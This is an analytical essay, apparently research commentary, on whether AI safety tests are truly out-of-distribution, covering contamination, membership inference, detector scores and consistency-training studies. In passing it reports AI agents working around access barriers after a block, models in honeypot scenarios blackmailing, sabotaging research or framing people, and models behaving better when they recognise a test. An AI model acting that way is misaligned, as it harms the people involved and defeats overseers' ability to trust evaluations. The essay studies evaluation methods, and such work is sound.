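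The choice of prompt may be enough to explain the peak. Researchers published this prompt after GPT-4 had frequently made the trade in response to it, and a prompt that stands out for causing failures will usually cause more failures than its rewordings. The 100 runs measure the failure rate precisely, but only for this one prompt. To test the idea properly, someone could write several hundred such prompts, publish a random half, and compare the two halves on models trained later.

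### Old tests against new ones

Comparing models' scores on an old benchmark and a newly written one, as Young did with guard models, does not require rewording each prompt. As with rewordings, though, the new test may just be harder.

Randomly splitting one benchmark in half would solve that problem. If the author publishes 500 prompts and keeps 500 private, the halves should be about equally hard, and a model with a true failure rate of 20% on both would rarely show a gap of more than five points by chance. But a gap near zero wouldn't rule out training on the published prompts, because that training could also teach the model to refuse the private ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a set of murder mysteries, its accuracy rose just as much on the other half. The author would therefore also need a test from a different source.

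Newly written prompts may not be new in content. *GuardNet* used a language model to write 50 test items, partly to create new variations, but acknowledges that the model may have reproduced attacks that were already public.

A model may also recognise a published prompt as a test and behave better for that reason. In a rewording experiment, this would look the same as if the model had learned the right reply. OpenAI suggests treating an evaluation much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded.

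### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version treats an unusually low perplexity as a sign that the text was included. Better versions compare the perplexity with another model's, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

Methods for testing whether a document was in the training data work poorly on large language models. Most pretraining text is used only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so a single document has little effect on the model. Many training documents also have near-copies outside the training data, which get almost the same scores. Some apparent successes came from comparing old texts that were in the data with newer ones that weren't, so the method only had to distinguish old writing from new.

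Post-training data are much smaller than pretraining data, and developers often train on them more than once, so they may leave stronger traces in the model. But it is hard to tell whether a particular refusal was in the training data. If the developer trained the model to predict only the replies, the evaluator would have to measure the refusal's probability given the prompt, and a model that gives the same apology to thousands of requests will give that apology a high probability whether or not it was trained on this request. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probability a model gives to text the user supplies.

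A method that detects training prompts better than chance can still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. Suppose it detects 20% of prompts that were in the training data and wrongly flags 5% of those that weren't. If 50 of 1,000 test prompts were in the data, it flags 10 of them and about 48 others, so only about one flag in six is correct. Averages over many prompts are more reliable, but they need a comparison group that differs only in whether the prompts were in the training data.

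Some researchers avoid the whole problem by training their own models on data they control, as Feng and colleagues did with their guard models.

### A detector that went from 1.000 to 0.000

Protect AI's detector scored an F1 of 1.000 on the *GuardNet* team's 50 items and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The team regards this as evidence of memorisation, but the details make other explanations at least as likely.

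The detector looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that try to override an application's own. Protect AI warns in the model card that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". JailbreakBench's plain requests, half of them harmful, contain no injections. The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the harmless ones, which is roughly what a working injection detector should do.

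The detector may even have been trained to let such requests through. One of the seven datasets that Protect AI names is Salad-Data, a collection of harmful questions. If the company labelled the plain questions there as harmless because they weren't injections, the detector failed on a kind of prompt that was common in its training data. The card doesn't give the labels, so this is only a possibility.

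The F1 of 0.000 also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. It can't be the best F1 over all thresholds, although the results table in *GuardNet* presents it that way. Flagging every prompt would catch all the harmful ones and be correct half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.667, exactly what an early version of GuardNet scored. The detector's AUROC was 0.600, so it ranked harmful prompts slightly better than chance but raised almost no alarms at the threshold used.

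The perfect score proves little either. A detector that is right 95% of the time would get all 50 items correct about 8% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time would do so about 60% of the time. Nobody measured how much the 50 items overlapped with the detector's training data. Protect AI reports an F1 of 95.5% on 20,000 prompts from datasets the detector did not train on. That result is hard to explain by memorisation alone, although those datasets may share attacks with the training data.

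It would help to search the seven named datasets for close matches to both tests, and to run the detector on newly written injections, since it was built to detect injections. If it did well on injections far from the named datasets, the change of task would be the better explanation for the 0.000.

### Release dates

A prompt written after a model's training ended can't have been copied into its training data, but that date is often later than people assume. The most recent data for GPT-6 Astra date from 6 August 2026, four weeks before its release, although OpenAI's web crawl ended in May. Anthropic collected some of the data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the month of its release. A benchmark published two months before either model's release could therefore be in that model's training data.

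Unpublished prompts can also end up in the training data. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, depending on users' settings, according to its public summary. An evaluator who tries private prompts on an older model in ChatGPT without opting out may therefore be adding them to the next model's training data.

Even a reliable date only rules out copying, because a new prompt can still resemble the training data. If someone wrote lock prompt A tomorrow, it would still be a request for a way through a neighbour's door. Dabas and colleagues found that later jailbreaks mostly recombine tactics from earlier ones, so a new attack can consist of familiar tactics.

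OpenAI built two of its tests for GPT-6 Astra after training had ended. In the first, a second model has just blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In the second, Astra meets a barrier such as an access error, which it worked around in 19% of runs. The two tests are equally recent, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5% on the first and 64% on the second, so the second was much harder from the start. It is impossible to tell from the dates which test is closer to the training data.

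### What a developer could release

A developer could answer most of these questions without publishing any training prompts. For each well-known safety test, it could report the share of prompts with an exact match in its safety data, the share that have a long run of words in common with an example in that data, and the distribution of nearest-neighbour distances under a public encoder. It would also need to give the same distances for held-out safety prompts, or outsiders couldn't interpret the numbers. Searching 100,000 examples for a few thousand test prompts takes little computation.

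Outside evaluators could submit their own prompts through a query service. Returning exact distances would be risky, because someone could start with "How do I pick the lock on my own door?", change one word at a time, and keep each change that reduces the distance. When the distance reaches zero, they have found a training prompt. A list of distant prompts might also show attackers where to look for weaknesses. Returning only "match", "near" or "far", limiting the number of queries and restricting access to approved auditors would reduce both risks.

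Neither company's EU summary contains distance scores or a way to query the safety data. The European Commission recommends that providers answer a similar query about copyright, in which a rightsholder asks whether the provider trained on protected works from a particular website. This is voluntary and covers web domains rather than prompts. The EU's AI Office won't check whether specific items were in the training data.

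OpenAI discloses how some of its tests relate to training. In each fixed jailbreak test, half the prompts were written by an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also calls the attackers in its multi-turn test "quite different" from those used in training. This is more informative than a release date, but two attackers with the same goal may write similar prompts. A distance between the test prompts and the training prompts would show how different they are.

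A measurement would also be easier to check than a written assurance. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Readers learned that it had also trained on the public test set only because Anthropic later corrected the card. The card's chart had at first shown scores on that test set, and Anthropic replaced them with scores from a semi-private set that it did not train on.

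Auditors could measure the distance between the test set and the safety training data under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI already gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, three days of access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, but searching the safety data would require a further agreement.

Access to models with and without safety training can partly replace access to the data. Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators to test different versions of a model, which can include one with harmlessness training and one without. An evaluator with both could measure how much safety training changed the refusal rate on each prompt. If it raised refusals from 10% to 95% on one prompt and from 10% to 15% on another, the training affected the first far more than the second, regardless of how far each prompt lies from the secret data.

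## What should a study report when it calls a safety test out-of-distribution?

Researchers who train a model have its safety data, so they can measure how far a test lies from it. A study that calls a test out-of-distribution should name the reference set, describe what is new about the test prompts, count those that copy or closely paraphrase prompts in the reference set, and show how refusal rates change with distance. Recent studies often report only one or two of these.

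### How recent studies justify the label

Many studies call a test out-of-distribution because its prompts come from a different dataset than the training prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trains a detector of harmful prompts on one public dataset and tests it on others, for example training on Aegis and testing on HarmBench and XSTest. The detector's F1 fell by 4 to 8 points on the other datasets. The paper supports calling these tests out-of-distribution by describing how the datasets differ, for example that Aegis contains adversarial prompts with detailed category labels. Such descriptions are useful, but two datasets of different kinds can still contain the same requests. *DNAlign* (2026) also describes its test prompts as lying outside the training distribution. It scores the replies on diversity, coherence, overall quality and safety, none of which measures how new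 the prompts are.

Testing on a different dataset is at least stricter than testing on a random split of the same one. Fomin trained a detector of malicious prompts and got an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data. When he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. A study could truthfully describe either figure as performance on unseen prompts.

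Other studies check for overlap. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making refusals more robust, states that one of its training sets overlaps with its attack tests "in topic but not in exact prompt". This discloses more than most such statements, but the training set could still contain paraphrases of the test prompts. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* ran its n-gram check on six groups of text from two tests of AI agents, including the harmful tasks and the descriptions of the agents' tools. It concludes only that the check found no evidence of verbatim leakage.

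Janiak and colleagues compared average embeddings only for their instruction tests. The OOD label alone explains little about the results on their two OOD safety tests, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. After safety training with direct preference optimisation, the model gave harmful answers to 12.6% of the BeaverTails prompts and 2.6% of the DataAdvisor prompts. After training with another method, ORPO, the rates were 39.0% and 50.1%, so DataAdvisor now had the higher rate, although the prompts and the training data were the same. A nearest-neighbour search would have been particularly useful for BeaverTails, because the research group that published it also published the training data.

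Studies also differ in their reference set. Ganguly and colleagues measured distance from safe prompts only, while Feng and colleagues audited their own training data for the property that was supposed to be new.

### Two studies of consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 HarmBench requests, each in plain form and with a jailbreak from an automated attack called PAIR. They tested the models on another 100 HarmBench requests in the same format, so the requests were new but came from the same source and used the same style of disguise. Attack success fell from 32–38% to at most 1%.

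They also trained a new attacker against each finished model. It succeeded on about 97% of the requests against untrained models, 5% after an older form of consistency training, and almost none after the new form. The paper is inconsistent about the 5% figure, since its abstract implies 13% and its introduction gives 87%. This attacker can produce new disguises, so its prompts may lie further from the training data. But its training also rewards every success, which would make its prompts harder at any distance.

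Their third test is clearer about what is new. It measures whether a model warns users about hidden dangers, such as giving whole cherry tomatoes to a toddler. The 5,616 training prompts and 5,681 test prompts cover different areas of safety, so a model can't pass by repeating warnings from its training. The new method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and about as well on the third.

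In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on HarmBench and tested them on two other datasets. On one of these, ClearHarm, the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The requests came from a new source, but the researchers disguised them with a mix of new jailbreaks and jailbreaks from the training data, and reported one score for both kinds of jailbreak.

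That makes the result hard to interpret. An attack success rate of 2.9% on 1,068 ClearHarm prompts is about 31 successes. If half the prompts used new jailbreaks and all 31 successes were among them, the rate for new jailbreaks would be 5.8%. If only a tenth of the prompts used new jailbreaks, it would be 29%. Reporting the two groups separately would have shown the actual rate.

### Training close to the test and far from it

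Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested what a model does on its own initiative rather than what it refuses. In their scenarios, which they call honeypots, Anthropic's model Claude works as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

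For the training data close to the test, they generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept transcripts in which the AI behaved well. For the data far from it, called "difficult advice", they wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the honeypots after each kind of training.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
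|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that discuss values and ethics | 3% |
| The same, scaled up to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting of the replies | 19% |

Training on the difficult advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data close to the test. But distance between prompts can't explain the effect of better replies, which reduced misbehaviour from 15% to 3% with the similar scenarios and from 19% to 1% with the difficult advice.

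In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result. A reader who saw only the honeypot scores would have thought the two models equally safe. This is a strong reason to report how close the training data are to the test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest on LessWrong, similarly argues that training on similar scenarios makes the evaluation less informative.

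Kutasov and colleagues did not measure any of these distances. They called the difficult advice data far from the test because the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma, and because the AI gives advice in a chat instead of acting with tools. The dataset does differ from the test in role and format, but it was aimed at the same problem. To generate it, the researchers started from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. In the one full example they print, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to do more without human approval.

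Measuring the distance from each training set to the audit would also help. The difficult advice may have done better on the audit because it teaches general principles, as the researchers believe, or simply because it resembles the audit's scenarios more than the honeypots do. If the audit were equally far from both training sets, the first explanation would be more convincing.

The same uncertainty affects the training material that Kutasov and colleagues call "extremely OOD", which consists of stories about well-behaved AIs and documents that discuss Claude's constitution. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers suspect that Claude treats a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned from science fiction. If so, the stories about well-behaved AIs are close to the test in the respect that matters most,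 because Claude treats the test as a story too.

The researchers argued that the test was new relative to *pretraining* because both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the honeypots. The models therefore could not have copied the honeypots, but by the researchers' own explanation, the pretraining data already contained many stories of the same kind.

The distinction between near and far data also affects how to read the scores of released models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the honeypots. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than a later model's. Sonnet 4.5, which scored almost perfectly, misbehaved much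 more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data, although the two models differ in many other ways.

### A complete measurement

Suppose an evaluator tests one of the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, chosen because its pretraining and safety data are both public. The reference set is the 52,123 harmful prompts that Tülu 3's safety data pair with refusals. The test set has 400 prompts made from HarmBench requests. Some are plain, some are embedded in stories, and 40 are written in a letter cipher. The size of the reference set is real, but the results below are invented.

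The evaluator first searches for copies, using exact matching and Tülu 3's 8-gram rule, and finds 20. The evaluator puts these in a separate group because deleting them would hide how well the model does on prompts it has already seen.

The other 380 prompts need a baseline. The evaluator sets aside 2,000 training prompts, keeping related prompts together, which leaves 50,123 in the reference set. Two encoders, A and B, then find the nearest neighbour of every held-out prompt and every test prompt. To put both encoders on one scale, the evaluator converts each cosine to a percentile:

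percentile of *t* = 100 × (number of held-out prompts with a lower nearest-neighbour similarity than *t*) / 2,000.

If only 80 held-out prompts have a lower similarity than a test prompt, its percentile is 4, which makes it unusual by the standards of the training data. Here are three of the test prompts:

| Test prompt | Cosine, A | Percentile, A | Cosine, B | Percentile, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
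| Breaking into a car | 0.71 | 38 | 0.90 | 41 |
| Forging a prescription | 0.53 | 4 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Breaking into a car, inside a long story | 0.51 | 3 | 0.88 | 29 |

The encoders agree about the first two prompts even though they give very different cosines. They disagree about the third, probably because encoder A's embedding mostly reflects the story.

Next, the evaluator reads the 60 closest pairs without looking at the model's replies, because the replies could influence the judgement. In 24 pairs, the test prompt and the training prompt are the same request in different words. Another 31 are different requests on the same subject, and five share only a format. The study can't describe the 24 paraphrases as new requests, even though the n-gram rule didn't catch them. Some of the most distant pairs are worth reading too, especially those with long stories.

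To measure coverage, the evaluator counts the test prompts at or above the 5th percentile, a threshold that 95% of the held-out prompts meet. With encoder A, 285 of the 380 test prompts (75%) meet it. With encoder B, 270 (71%) do.

The last measurement is how familiar the prompts are from pretraining. The 40 cipher prompts have a higher perplexity under the base model than 95% of held-out pretraining documents, and the model also fails to answer harmless questions in the same cipher. The cipher prompts therefore get a separate row in the results.

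The table groups the prompts by their percentile with encoder A. It counts safe replies instead of refusals, because a garbled reply to a cipher is harmless but isn't a refusal.

| Band | Prompts | Safe replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Near (50th percentile or above) | 110 | 90% | 83–94% |
| Middle (5th to 50th) | 175 | 80% | 73–85% |
| Far (below the 5th), readable | 55 | 60% | 47–72% |
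| Far, unreadable | 40 | 100% | 91–100% |

The overall rate of 83% hides the weak result on distant prompts that the model can read, where only 60% of the replies are safe. Combining the two far rows would also hide it, by giving a rate of 77%. The number of prompts in each band matters because the 60% comes from only 55 prompts and could easily be off by ten points.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

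The evaluator can repeat the analysis with encoder B, and then with encoder A and a larger reference set. The larger set contains all 110,800 prompts in the safety data, including harmless ones with helpful replies. The table leaves out the copies and the cipher prompts, and its results are again invented.

| Encoder and reference set | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, refused harmful prompts | 90% of 110 | 80% of 175 | 60% of 55 |
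| B, refused harmful prompts | 81% of 120 | 81% of 150 | 77% of 70 |
| A, all safety prompts | 81% of 140 | 80% of 175 | 76% of 25 |

Only the first row shows a clear decline with distance. A study that reported only the second row could conclude that refusals generalise well, even though both rows use the same model, prompts and replies. Reporting coverage would not reveal the problem, because the two encoders gave similar coverage figures but placed different prompts in the far band.

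Reading the prompts can explain the disagreement. In this example, A's far band is mostly requests inside stories, while B's is mostly requests on rare subjects, so the model is weak against disguised requests rather than rare subjects. With the larger reference set, 30 of the disguised requests moved to the near band because they resemble harmless role-play prompts that the model learned to answer, which gives little reason to expect a refusal.

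A study can also check whether the far prompts were harder from the start by testing the same base model with the same post-training but without the safety data. Suppose this model replies safely to 30% of the near prompts, 28% of the middle ones and 12% of the far ones. If the final model's rates are 90%, 80% and 60%, safety training added 60, 52 and 48 percentage points. The final model's near and far rates differ by 30 points, but 18 of those points were there without any safety data.

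### Should a distance score be required?

A conference or regulator could require a distance score for any test that a study calls OOD. One objection is that authors could easily game the score. They could make a test look more distant by adding a paragraph of fiction to every prompt or leaving part of the safety data out of the reference set, without changing what the prompts ask for. They could also try several encoders and report whichever supports their conclusion.

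A novelty score can also suggest more precision than it has. If one test scores 0.34 and another 0.31, a second encoder may well reverse their order. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. They warn that benchmark scores and safety metrics can improve while it is still unclear whether the models have the properties those numbers represent. They recommend reporting different kinds of evidence separately instead of combining them into a single safety score. A single novelty score would have much the same weakness.

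The best objection is that a plain description may be more informative. A reader can learn exactly what the model had to generalise across from "In training, the user faced the dilemma; in the test, the AI does", but not from a cosine of 0.6. Han and colleagues' split by area of safety is informative for the same reason.

These are good arguments against relying on a score alone, but a study can report both a score and a description. A description may be wrong about the training data, as MOOD's audit suggested for some of its test sets, or leave out an important similarity, as with the difficult advice. A search for the closest pairs could reveal either problem. Gaming the score would also be less of a concern if authors had to choose the encoder and reference set before seeing the model's replies, and if tests didn't have to reach a minimum distance.

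For the difficult advice, Kutasov and colleagues could keep the description of who faces the dilemma. They could also report the share of training conversations in which the AI has tools and the distances from each training set to both the honeypots and the audit, and print the twenty closest pairs.
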